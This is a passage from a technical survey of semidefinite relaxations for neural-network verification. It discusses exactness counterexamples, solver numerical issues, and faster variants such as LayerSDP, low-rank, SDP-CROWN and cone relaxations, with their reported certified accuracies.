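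For a single neuron whose input varies over an interval, they prove that the relaxation is exact if the centre of the pre-activation's range is at or above zero. This condition is stronger than necessary. By the formula for one neuron in the previous section, the upper bound is exact if the range extends at most three times as far below zero as above it. Beyond that, the bound is too high. For a pre-activation between $-5$ and 1, for example, the relaxation allows an average output of 1.125, although the true maximum is 1.

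For one layer and a rectangular input set, the analysis assumes that each neuron has its own separate input. The problem then splits into one problem per neuron, and the single-neuron condition determines whether the relaxation is exact for each. The running example on a box centred at zero has this form, so its bound $nr$ is exact. The two-neuron network mixes its inputs, and its bound of 2.41 shows that exactness can fail without this assumption.

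An ellipsoidal input set is the one that matches Gaussian noise, because a Gaussian confidence region is an ellipsoid. Here Azuma and colleagues claim that the relaxation is always exact for one hidden layer. The running example on a ball agrees with this, but the claim is false in general. Take

$$f(x) = |w_1 \cdot x| + |w_2 \cdot x| + |w_3 \cdot x|$$

on the unit disc, where the $w_i$ are unit vectors at angles of 120 degrees to one another. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has one hidden layer of six. Its true maximum is 2, attained along any of the three vectors. But the relaxation bounds each absolute value only by the root of the average of $(w_i \cdot x)^2$. Suppose the invented inputs are spread evenly over all directions. Each of these averages is then $\tfrac12$, and the bound is $3/\sqrt2$, or about 2.12.

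The gap in the proof is a step that replaces each hidden output's vector with its component along the axis. The proof keeps the coefficients that express the inputs in terms of those vectors, even though they can change when the vectors do. In the example, this step would make both ReLUs of each absolute value positive at once, which is impossible for any real input.

A 6% gap in the maximum changes the probability bound by more than 6%. Suppose the input is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and the specification is $f(x) \le 6$. An exact verifier can certify a disc of radius 3, which bounds the violation probability by 0.011. The relaxation certifies a radius of only 2.83, which raises the bound to 0.018. The true violation probability is about 0.008.

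### When a linear bound is tighter

The basic semidefinite relaxation can be looser than interval arithmetic. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, interval arithmetic gives the correct bound of 0, while the semidefinite program without ranges for the hidden units gives $\tfrac12$. The basic program is therefore not always the tightest convex relaxation, although the semidefinite relaxation is commonly described that way, including in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025).

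The basic program can also lose on a single neuron with a correct input range, because its limit on the output can curve above the triangle. Let $x$ lie in $[-1, 2]$ and maximise $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac23 x$. The true maximum is $\tfrac23$, at both ends of the interval. The upper side of the triangle is $y \le \tfrac23(x + 1)$, so the linear bound is $\tfrac23$ as well. The semidefinite program allows

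$$-\frac{P[x]}{6} + \frac12\sqrt{P[x] + 2},$$

which reaches $\tfrac{17}{24}$, about 0.71, at $P[x] = \tfrac14$.

The semidefinite program must contain every constraint of the linear program, computed from the same or tighter ranges, to guarantee that its bound is never worse. These constraints include the upper side of the triangle for each unstable neuron and the equation $y = z$ or $y = 0$ for each stable one. The first column of any allowed matrix then satisfies the linear program, so the semidefinite maximum cannot exceed the linear one. A user has to add the upper side of the triangle for an unstable neuron unless its range is symmetric around zero.

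LayerSDP, which Ben Batten and colleagues published in 2021, does so. It also replaces the large matrix with smaller overlapping ones, each covering two adjacent layers. This split alone does not loosen the bound, because no constraint multiplies values from non-adjacent layers. In the one-neuron example, the added line restores the exact value of $\tfrac23$. The line does not tighten the bound for the two-neuron network, because the triangle allows each output to average 1.5 and the average at the semidefinite optimum is already 1.21.

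Even with these lines, the guarantee applies only to linear relaxations that treat each neuron separately. Multi-neuron constraints can still give a tighter bound, as they do on the two-neuron network. Bound propagation with branching can also give a tighter bound.

### Cuts that limit the spread

In a real run, every weighted sum $a \cdot v$ of the network's values has a single value. In a mixture it varies between runs, with variance

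$$a^\top P a - \big(a \cdot P[v]\big)^2,$$

where $P[v]$ is the first column of the matrix. Positive semidefiniteness keeps this variance from being negative. Requiring it to be at most zero would make the relaxation exact, but that condition is not convex.

A verifier can approximate the missing condition by splitting a variable's range. The mixture for the two-neuron network has $x_2 = \pm1$, with mean 0 and variance 1. Every real input has $x_2$ either in $[-1, 0]$ or in $[0, 1]$. On the right half, $x_2^2 \le x_2$, so a mean of zero would force $P[x_2^2]$ to zero. Solving the relaxation on each half gives a bound of about 2.19, down from 2.41. The verifier can also look for a linear inequality that holds on both halves but excludes the current mixture, and add it to the original program instead of keeping two subproblems.

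*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), by Ziye Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi, builds cuts of this type. After each solve, the method uses an auxiliary linear program to search for a valid inequality that the current loose solution violates, then adds it and solves again. Ma and Sojoudi report that the relaxation gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Exact verification is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, any such scheme will need either many rounds or slow rounds on some networks.

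### Nonnegative runs and nonnegative products

Brown and colleagues remove the gap in a single step, at the price of a program that nobody can solve efficiently. They write each pre-activation as a difference,

$$z = z^+ - z^-, \qquad z^+ \ge 0, \quad z^- \ge 0, \quad z^+ z^- = 0,$$

so that $z^+$ is the ReLU's output. They treat the inputs in the same way and turn the remaining inequalities into equations with nonnegative slack variables. Every quantity in the vector $v$ is now nonnegative.

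The new program requires the matrix to be completely positive, meaning that it is an average of matrices $vv^\top$ whose vectors $v$ have no negative entries. The product $z^+ z^-$ is then never negative, so if it averages zero, it must be zero for every $v$. This rules out the cancellation that makes the ordinary relaxation loose. The program also requires the squared error in each layer's linear equations to average zero, so every $v$ satisfies those equations. Each $v$ therefore describes a real run of the network, and the average output of these runs cannot exceed the true maximum.

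The resulting program has a linear objective and a convex feasible set, but checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. Both conditions are necessary for complete positivity and quick to check. For matrices with up to four rows, they are also sufficient, but larger matrices can meet both without being completely positive.

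Requiring nonnegative entries is enough to make the bound exact for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$. The ReLU equation for $w$ is $P[w^2] = -P[yw]$. Since $P[yw]$ must now be nonnegative, $P[w^2]$ must be zero, and the bound drops from $\tfrac12$ to the true value. The condition also excludes the mixture that gives the bound of 2.41, because the product of the two neurons' negative parts averages $-0.21$ in that mixture. In tests by Brown and colleagues, leaving out the nonnegativity of the products caused relative errors between $10^2$ and $10^4$.

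*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tested the doubly non-negative relaxation on random networks with two inputs, each between $-1$ and 0.1, and weights and biases drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$. On 100 networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons, the paper's fast version matched the exact minimum in 95% of cases. It then varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and the depth of networks with four neurons per hidden layer, using 100 networks per setting. The relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances, while the bounds from the 2018 relaxation became looser as the networks grew.

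The fast version searches only over matrices of rank at most two, and it found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting. When it stops at a local optimum, the value it returns is not a sound bound, so Zhang, Papalia and colleagues check each solution with a separate optimality certificate. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) had already combined a low-rank search with optimality certificates for the original relaxation.

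These networks are tiny, and none was trained. A standard solver for the full relaxation ran out of memory on a network with eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons, even though the input set was a single point. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the relaxation is exact as often on larger, trained networks. Their formulation also assumes an input set with flat faces, so a user who wanted a Gaussian ellipsoid as the input set would have to add its quadratic constraint.

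### Interior-point vanishing

Tightening the program helps only if a solver can still solve it. Most semidefinite solvers use interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through matrices whose eigenvalues are all strictly positive. These methods need the program to be strictly feasible, meaning that at least one such matrix satisfies all the constraints. Otherwise, the best multipliers may be infinitely large, and the bound they give may not equal the relaxation's maximum. The solver normally stops when these two values agree, so it may never stop, and rounding errors can make its result inaccurate.

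Ueda and colleagues found that verification programs for deep networks lose strict feasibility, which they call interior-point vanishing. For example, a neuron that is always off has upper limit $u = 0$, so the range condition forces $P[y^2] = 0$, and a positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has a zero eigenvalue. A verifier can delete neurons known to be always off, but a neuron with range $[0, u]$ and a tiny positive $u$ still limits the smallest eigenvalue to at most $u^2$.

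Small weights have a similar effect. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the ReLU equation implies

$$P[y^2] \;\le\; (1 + T)\,\big(b^2 + \|w\|^2\big),$$

where $T$ is an upper limit on the summed squares of the previous layer's values. One neuron with small weights and a small bias can therefore push the smallest eigenvalue towards zero. This inequality does not by itself prove that depth is harmful, since $T$ can grow from layer to layer. The evidence for the effect of depth is experimental.

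In that experiment, Ueda and colleagues computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue can take, using a solver with 512-bit arithmetic. The networks had 20 neurons per layer and classified MNIST digits shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. The average fell from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with two layers to $4 \times 10^{-9}$ with eight. With ten layers, the solver finished only 18% of the problems and returned slightly negative averages, which must be numerical errors because the true value cannot be negative. The trend would give a value near $10^{-10}$ for ten layers, about the size of the error, so the interior may have vanished or may only be too thin for the solver to use.

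They tried five remedies. One allows an error of up to 0.01 in each ReLU equation, and another removes the ranges of the hidden neurons while keeping those of the inputs. The table compares these two with the earlier programs on full-size MNIST images, with 50 problems per depth. It gives the share of problems on which a standard-precision solver reduced the gap to below $10^{-6}$.

| Layers | 2018 relaxation | LayerSDP | Error allowed in ReLU equations | Hidden ranges removed |
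|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The other three remedies rescale the matrix, rescale the network's weights, or replace the ReLU with a function that has a small slope for negative inputs. None of them solved more than 8% of the problems with ten layers. Across all depths, the earlier methods failed on 144 of 350 problems (41%), and removing the hidden ranges solved 127 of these (88%).

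Here, a problem counts as solved when the solver finds its optimum, even if that optimum does not prove the network robust. Removing constraints keeps the bound sound but can only loosen it. Ueda and colleagues report that removing the ranges loosens the bound only slightly, and conclude that these constraints bring no benefit and even do harm. But they measured the loosening only on problems that every method could solve, which excludes nearly all the deep networks that removing the ranges is meant to help. Hidden ranges can tighten a bound considerably. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, adding one lowered the bound from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac18$. A verifier may therefore do better to drop the ranges only when the solver fails.

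## What semidefinite verification costs and how the cost is cut

Each semidefinite program in the 2018 experiments took about 25 minutes to solve, and verifying an image with ten possible labels requires solving nine of them. Bound propagation handles networks of that size in about a second. Researchers have therefore since tried to keep most of the semidefinite bound's tightness with much less computation.

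### The cost of a standard solver

The matrix has one row for every input and hidden neuron, plus one for the number 1, so the number of entries grows with the square of the network's size. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Sumanth Dathathri, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues put the running time of interior-point solvers at the order of $n^6$ and their memory at the order of $n^4$. For a network with $n = 1000$ neurons, inputs included, this means

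$$n^6 = 10^{18} \text{ operations} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n^4 = 10^{12} \text{ stored numbers}.$$

At standard precision, the numbers take up 8 terabytes, and a computer performing $10^{11}$ operations per second would need about four months. Doubling the network's size multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16.

These exponents describe the worst case. At each step, an interior-point solver solves a linear system with one unknown per constraint, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns and memory proportional to its square. A matrix with $n$ rows can have on the order of $n^2$ constraints, which gives the exponents 6 and 4. But the 2018 relaxation has only a few constraints per neuron, so its systems are much smaller. This is why a desktop processor could solve it for 784 pixels and 500 hidden neurons, and why Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the complexity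 cubic in *SDP-CROWN*. The higher exponents apply when a verifier constrains every pair of neurons, as the doubly non-negative relaxation does.

### A sound bound at every step

DeepSDP's multipliers prove a bound only if the matrix they produce has no positive eigenvalue. Enforcing this condition accounts for most of the solver's computation. Dathathri and colleagues let the multipliers violate the condition, but add a penalty to the bound when they do.

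They first use the known range of each of the network's $N$ values to rescale it to lie between $-1$ and 1. Let $v$ be the vector of the number 1 and these values. Adding the constraints to the output, weighted by multipliers $\lambda$, gives a quadratic function

$$c(\lambda) + \tfrac12\, v^\top M(\lambda)\, v,$$

which is at least as large as the output in every real run. Every entry of $v$ has size at most 1, so its squared length is at most $N + 1$. If $\mu$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M(\lambda)$, then

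$$\text{output} \;\le\; c(\lambda) + \frac{N+1}{2}\,\max(0, \mu).$$

This holds for any permitted multipliers, so a gradient method can lower the right side step by step and stop at any time with a sound bound. (The published version has a second set of multipliers that makes the search smoother.)

The running example shows what stopping early costs. On a ball of radius $r$, the proof from the earlier section works for every $\lambda > 0$ and gives

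$$f(x) \;\le\; \lambda r^2 + \frac{n}{4\lambda}.$$

For 100 inputs and the ball that holds 99% of the noise, $\lambda \approx 0.43$ is best and gives 116.5. Stopping at $\lambda = 0.3$ gives 124, and even $\lambda = 0.1$ gives 264, well below the triangle relaxation's 641.

The method finds the eigenvector for $\mu$ with the Lanczos algorithm, which only multiplies $M(\lambda)$ by vectors. Each product takes about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the network. The matrix is never stored, so memory grows in proportion to the number of neurons. But Lanczos can underestimate the largest eigenvalue, which makes the bound slightly too low, so the final certificate uses a full eigenvalue computation. This took 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step.

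In 2020, the method raised certified accuracy on an adversarially trained MNIST network with about 10,000 neurons from 0.4% with a linear relaxation to 87.8%, at a radius of 0.1 per pixel. The network's accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on certified accuracy, was 95.2%. On a CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 5.8% to 39.6%, with an upper limit of 53.0%. A single verification problem on these networks could take three hours on a graphics processor. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 20,000 neurons, the method certified only 32.8% of images, against an upper limit of 64.0%. Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap between certified accuracy and the upper limit widens on larger networks.

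Some of the improvement came from tighter ranges for the hidden neurons. On the adversarially trained network from 2018, the new method certified 91% of images, compared with 82% for the interior-point solver, although both solve equivalent programs. The new method certified more because Dathathri and colleagues computed the ranges with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. Ueda and colleagues found that removing these ranges made deep programs easier to solve, but here tightening them let the method certify many more images.

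### Splitting the matrix by layers

LayerSDP omits the products of values from non-neighbouring layers, which none of the basic ReLU constraints use. This does not loosen the bound, because of a classical theorem on incomplete matrices. If the known entries form overlapping blocks with a chordal structure, the missing entries can be filled in to make the full matrix positive semidefinite exactly when every block is positive semidefinite. A feedforward network has this structure, with one block for each pair of neighbouring layers.

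For a network with 100 inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the full matrix has 1,101 rows, and splitting replaces it with ten matrices of 201 rows. If the computation grows with the cube of the number of rows, splitting reduces it by a factor of 16, and if it grows with the sixth power, by a factor of 2,700. However, the program also needs equations that make neighbouring blocks agree where they overlap, and their number grows with the square of the layer's width. Splitting doesn't help a network with one hidden layer, because its matrix is already a single block.

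Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, timed the unsplit and split versions on MNIST networks with nine layers. With 100 neurons per layer, splitting reduced the average time per image from 6,717 to 559 seconds. With 200 per layer, the average fell from 48,817 seconds (more than 13 hours) to 906 seconds. The split version also deletes neurons that are always off, so splitting may not explain the whole speedup.

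But splitting limits how a verifier can tighten the bound. Constraints between neurons in different layers tightened DeepSDP's bounds considerably, and those between distant layers use the matrix entries that splitting removes.

### Searching over low-rank matrices

When the relaxation is nearly exact, its optimal matrix often has low rank, so storing the whole matrix wastes space. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* writes the matrix as $P = UU^\top$, where $U$ has $n$ rows and only $r$ columns. For $n = 1000$ and $r = 10$, this leaves 10,000 unknowns instead of about 500,000. A matrix of this form is always positive semidefinite, so the program no longer needs an explicit semidefinite constraint.

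Limiting the rank removes some of the impossible mixtures, so the global minimum of the margin over these matrices is at least as tight as the full relaxation's bound. At $r = 1$, this minimum is the exact worst case. But the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum above the true worst case. A verifier that used this value as a bound could certify an unsafe network.

The multipliers that the solver returns with its solution provide a way to check it. They define a constant $z_0$ and a matrix $S$ such that the margin is at least $z_0 + v^\top S v$ in every real run. If the squares of all entries of $v$ add up to at most $R^2$, then

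$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; z_0 + R^2 \min\big(0,\, \mu_{\min}(S)\big),$$

where $\mu_{\min}(S)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. This is the same eigenvalue penalty as before, and it holds however the solver found the multipliers. If the solution is a global minimum and its rank is high enough to match the full relaxation, the bound and the solver's value agree, under a technical condition on the constraints. Otherwise, the eigenvector for a negative eigenvalue shows how to improve the solution by adding a column to $U$. The paper proves that this process reaches a certified global optimum in polynomial time, assuming that the search does not get stuck at the corner of a ReLU.

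A low-rank factorisation reduces computation, but its certificate cannot be tighter than the full relaxation's bound, because the programs for all ranks have the same dual. The factorisation also applies to tighter relaxations, and *(DNN)²* uses it for the doubly non-negative relaxation.

Salman and colleagues had used an adversarially trained network to demonstrate the convex relaxation barrier. On that network, with perturbations in a Euclidean ball, the linear relaxation certified 20.9% of images and α,β-CROWN with branching certified 67.2%. The low-rank method, with a rank of at most 10, certified 76.2%, close to the upper limit of 77.4% established by the attack. It took about as long as the best linear relaxation, which solves separate programs to find each neuron's range and is itself too slow for large networks.

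### Semidefinite coupling inside a linear bound

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes that bound propagation computes and uses the semidefinite relaxation only to improve the constant term, so it needs no large matrix.

The argument is short for one layer of ReLUs on a ball of radius $r$ around the origin. We want a linear lower bound on $c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with slopes $g$. If $x_i$ is positive, $c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - g_i x_i$ equals $(c_i - g_i)|x_i|$, and if $x_i$ is negative, it equals $g_i|x_i|$. With $s_i = \max(0,\, g_i - c_i,\, -g_i)$, it is never below $-s_i|x_i|$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

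$$c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\ge\; g \cdot x - r\,\|s\|_2.$$

Ordinary bound propagation replaces the ball with the box around it and subtracts $r\,\|s\|_1$, the sum of the entries of $s$ times $r$. This can be up to $\sqrt n$ times as large. In the running example all $s_i$ are $\tfrac12$, and the new bound becomes

$$f(x) \;\le\; \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n x_i + \tfrac12\sqrt n\, r.$$

Its maximum on the ball is $\sqrt n\, r$, which is the true value. For 100 inputs, the constant term is a tenth of the one in bound propagation, and the final bound falls from $55r$ to $10r$.

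For a ball around another point $\hat x$, Chiu and colleagues derive the constant term

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big(\|\hat x\|_2^2 - r^2\big) - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\|s\|_2^2.$$

Here we compute $s$ as before, but shift every slope $g_i$ by $\lambda \hat x_i$. The result is valid for every $\lambda > 0$. Each layer has its own $\lambda$, which the verifier adjusts by gradient ascent together with the slopes.

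Their exactness theorem shows that no larger constant works for the given slopes, but it covers only a ball around the origin and a single layer in which each ReLU takes a different coordinate as input. Away from the origin, the new constant can be slightly worse than the one from bound propagation. For the single neuron with range $[-1, 2]$ from the previous section, bound propagation gives $-\tfrac23$, while the formula gives at best $-\tfrac{17}{24}$. Both constants are valid, so a verifier can use the larger one.

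Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on 200 images per network, after retraining the networks to limit how strongly they can amplify a change in the input. The largest was a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. At radius 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of images in 73 seconds each, against an upper limit of 72.5%. α-CROWN certified 2.5%, and β-CROWN certified 5% in 289 seconds. A crude method that multiplies the largest stretch factors of all the layers certified 47.5% in about a second. Much of the result therefore depends on how the networks were trained.

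SDP-CROWN gains speed by giving up some tightness. On a small MNIST network at radius 1, it certified 32.5%, while the low-rank semidefinite method certified 53%.

### Small cones in place of a large matrix

If a matrix is positive semidefinite, so is every $2 \times 2$ block on its diagonal. For two values $a$ and $b$, this requires the square of the entry for $ab$ to be at most the product of the entries for $a^2$ and $b^2$. This is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a condition on a large matrix. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) keeps the triangle relaxation and adds such constraints for a few selected products.

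The proof that the semidefinite relaxation is exact on the running example uses only $2 \times 2$ blocks, so a cone relaxation with the $n$ products $x_i y_i$ would also be exact there. In an ordinary network, each ReLU equation involves the products of its output with all of its inputs. A layer with 784 inputs and 500 neurons has 392,000 such products, but the standard setting uses at most 16 of them, plus 16 products of values within a layer. These are chosen by their estimated effect on the final bound, and interval arithmetic covers the rest.

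The table gives the results on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, at radius 0.1 per pixel. In a staged method, a fast verifier runs first and slower ones handle only the cases it leaves undecided.

| Verifier | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 12.31% | not reported |
| Cone relaxation | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Full semidefinite program | 86.15% | 328.98 |
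| Staged by image: linear, then semidefinite | 86.15% | 168.33 |
| Staged by image: cone, then semidefinite | 86.15% | 91.86 |
| Staged by class: linear, cone, semidefinite | 86.15% | 70.61 |
| Staged by class, with constraints added in steps | 86.15% | 45.06 |
| Upper limit from an attack | 90.00% | |

The full program's 329 minutes come to about 37 minutes for each of the nine rival labels, which is plausible compared with the 25 minutes from 2018. Maleki and colleagues do not state how many images they used. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 130, which would give the cone relaxation's result a statistical uncertainty of about four percentage points.

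The cone relaxation is a thousand times faster than the full semidefinite program and certifies more than half as many images. The cones may not account for all of its advantage over the linear relaxation, because the linear verifier is Wong and Kolter's fast method, which can be looser than the full triangle relaxation.

Staging does not reduce certified accuracy. A proof from any sound verifier is enough, so the combination certifies everything its last stage would certify alone. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) introduced the image-by-image version in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. The newer version works on one rival label at a time and stops as soon as the last stage fails on any label. Its 70.61 minutes correspond to about two semidefinite programs per image instead of nine. Adding the constraints in steps saves more time because each partial program gives a sound bound,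 so the solver can stop once that bound proves the label safe.

In practice, a staged method can certify more images than its last stage does alone. In one test in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, a linear verifier certified 14% of images, a semidefinite one 22% and the combination 36%, while the time fell from 156 to 72 minutes. Since 14% and 22% add up to 36%, the semidefinite verifier certified none of the images that the linear one did. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues explain that the semidefinite verifier's solver often failed to converge.

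### One program for all classes

Certifying a CIFAR-100 image, which has 100 possible labels, normally takes 99 semidefinite programs. Boyer and colleagues combine them into one. They add a variable $\beta_j$ for each rival label $j$, which is 1 for the label with the smallest margin and 0 for the others, and minimise

$$f_c(x) - \sum_{j \ne c} \beta_j f_j(x) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_{j \ne c} \beta_j = 1.$$

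The exact form gives the smallest of the 99 margins. The relaxation adds the $\beta_j$ to the matrix for the last two hidden layers, which then contains the products of the $\beta_j$ and the neurons.

With otherwise identical constraints, the combined relaxation cannot give a better bound than the worst one from the separate relaxations, because setting one $\beta_j$ to 1 recovers the program for that label. It can also mix several labels in one solution, which may loosen the bound further. But solving one program instead of one per label leaves time for many more cuts, which Boyer and colleagues obtain by multiplying pairs of valid linear inequalities.

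They also remove always-on neurons by substituting their linear expressions. The substitution creates products between distant layers, which the split matrices do not contain, so the method replaces these products with linear bounds. This loosens the relaxation slightly but often cuts the solving time by 40% or more.

On a CIFAR-100 network that classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, the combined program certified 121 of the 139 at a radius of only 0.001. It took an average of 35 minutes per image, while the layer-by-layer method with separate programs took 20 hours on the one image tested.

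The results for ten classes are mixed. On the MNIST network with 200 neurons per layer, the combined program certified 71 of 100 images in 5,054 seconds each, while separate layer-by-layer programs certified 56 in 906 seconds each. On the network with 100 neurons per layer, the combined program certified 25 of 96 images in 5,896 seconds each, while the separate programs certified 41 in 559 seconds each. The combined program is therefore most useful for datasets with many labels.

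### A tighter relaxation or more branching

A verifier with a fixed time limit can compute one tight bound or many loose ones on smaller subproblems. On Chiu and colleagues' small MNIST network, branching was the best choice with three minutes per image, and the semidefinite relaxation was the best with 18 minutes. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of images in 2.5 seconds each. A version of β-CROWN with branching and cutting planes certified 41% in 173 seconds each. The low-rank semidefinite method took about 18 minutes per image and certified 53%, close to the upper limit of 54%.

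On the large CIFAR-10 network, branching and cutting planes raised certified accuracy only from 2.5% to 6%, while SDP-CROWN reached 63.5% in a quarter of the time. Bound propagation loses precision at every layer when the input set is a ball, and fixing a few of the 65,000 neurons hardly changes this.

The best evidence for branching comes from tests that use input boxes and networks trained to be verifiable, which tend to have few unstable neurons. Maleki and colleagues compared their cone relaxation with α,β-CROWN on such networks. Where both methods finished, their certified accuracies differed by less than three percentage points. They took about the same time on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the cone relaxation took 305 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN took 120. When Maleki and colleagues tested two MNIST networks at a radius 50% larger than in training, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory, while the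 cone relaxation certified 8% of images on one network and 7% on the other. They acknowledge that α,β-CROWN might finish with more memory or other settings.

If bound propagation processes 1,000 branch-and-bound subproblems per second, it can process about 20 million in the 5.5 hours that the full semidefinite program takes per image, enough to try every on-off combination of 24 neurons. In the similar network that Raghunathan and colleagues tested, about 375 of the 500 hidden neurons were unstable. Branch and bound can succeed without trying every combination, but only if most of the looseness in the bound comes from a small number of neurons.

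The two approaches also work together. Branching clearly raised the certified accuracy of affine-image propagation, while β-CROWN, which branches from much looser bounds, did far worse on confidence balls. For these balls, it therefore makes sense to tighten the relaxation first and use the remaining time for branching.

### From certified sets to Gaussian noise

All these experiments test worst-case perturbations, but each certified set also gives a probability bound. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a box that extends $4.36\sigma$ in every direction contains 99% of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A certificate at radius 0.1 therefore guarantees, with probability at least 99%, that noise with standard deviation 0.023 (about six of the 256 grey levels) leaves the label unchanged. The certificate assumes that the system clips pixel values to the valid range. In the table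 above, the full program gives this guarantee for 86% of the images and the cone relaxation for 52%.

Random sampling can establish the same claim with confidence $1 - \delta$, where $\delta = 10^{-6}$, if 1,375 samples produce no violation. A network this small can process them in less than a second. The semidefinite certificate takes at least 45 minutes, but it holds with certainty and also covers an attacker who stays inside the box.

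The ball that contains 99% of the noise has a radius of $29.6\sigma$. If the margin depends about equally on all pixels, the ball is better than the box and can certify noise up to four times as strong, but the box is better if the margin depends on only a few pixels. The experiments with SDP-CROWN and the low-rank method already used balls, and the cone relaxation needs only one more linear constraint, on the sum of the squared inputs. A change of coordinates handles correlated noise, as it does for box splitting.

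But the certified balls are again small. The radius of 8/255 on the large CIFAR-10 network corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about a seventh of a grey level.

One experiment by Dathathri and colleagues comes closer to random noise by verifying the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a random Gaussian code into an image. For half of the test images, they proved that the reconstruction error stays below a limit when each coordinate of the code moves by up to half a standard deviation. Interval arithmetic worked only for moves of up to a hundredth of a standard deviation. However, the larger range contains 38% of the distribution when the code has one coordinate and less than 1% when it has five, so the result gives almost no information about the probability of a large error.

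SDP-CROWN can also recover part of what a confidence region loses, because its result is a linear function, which one can treat as a random variable, as *PROVEN* does. In the running example on a ball of radius $r$, a violation requires

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n x_i \;>\; c - \tfrac12\sqrt n\, r,$$

and the left side is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt n/2$. Adding the probability of leaving the ball gives a sound bound on the violation probability. For 100 inputs and $r \approx 11.9$, it certifies a threshold of about 72 at the 99% level. This compares with 116.5 for an exact verifier on the 99% ball, 211 for *PROVEN* on a box and a true value of about 54. For $n = 2$ and $c = 3$, it lowers the bound on the violation probability from the exact verifier's 0.105 to 0.084. The SDP-CROWN experiments did not test this combination, and in a deep network the constant term would also contain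 the errors of every layer.
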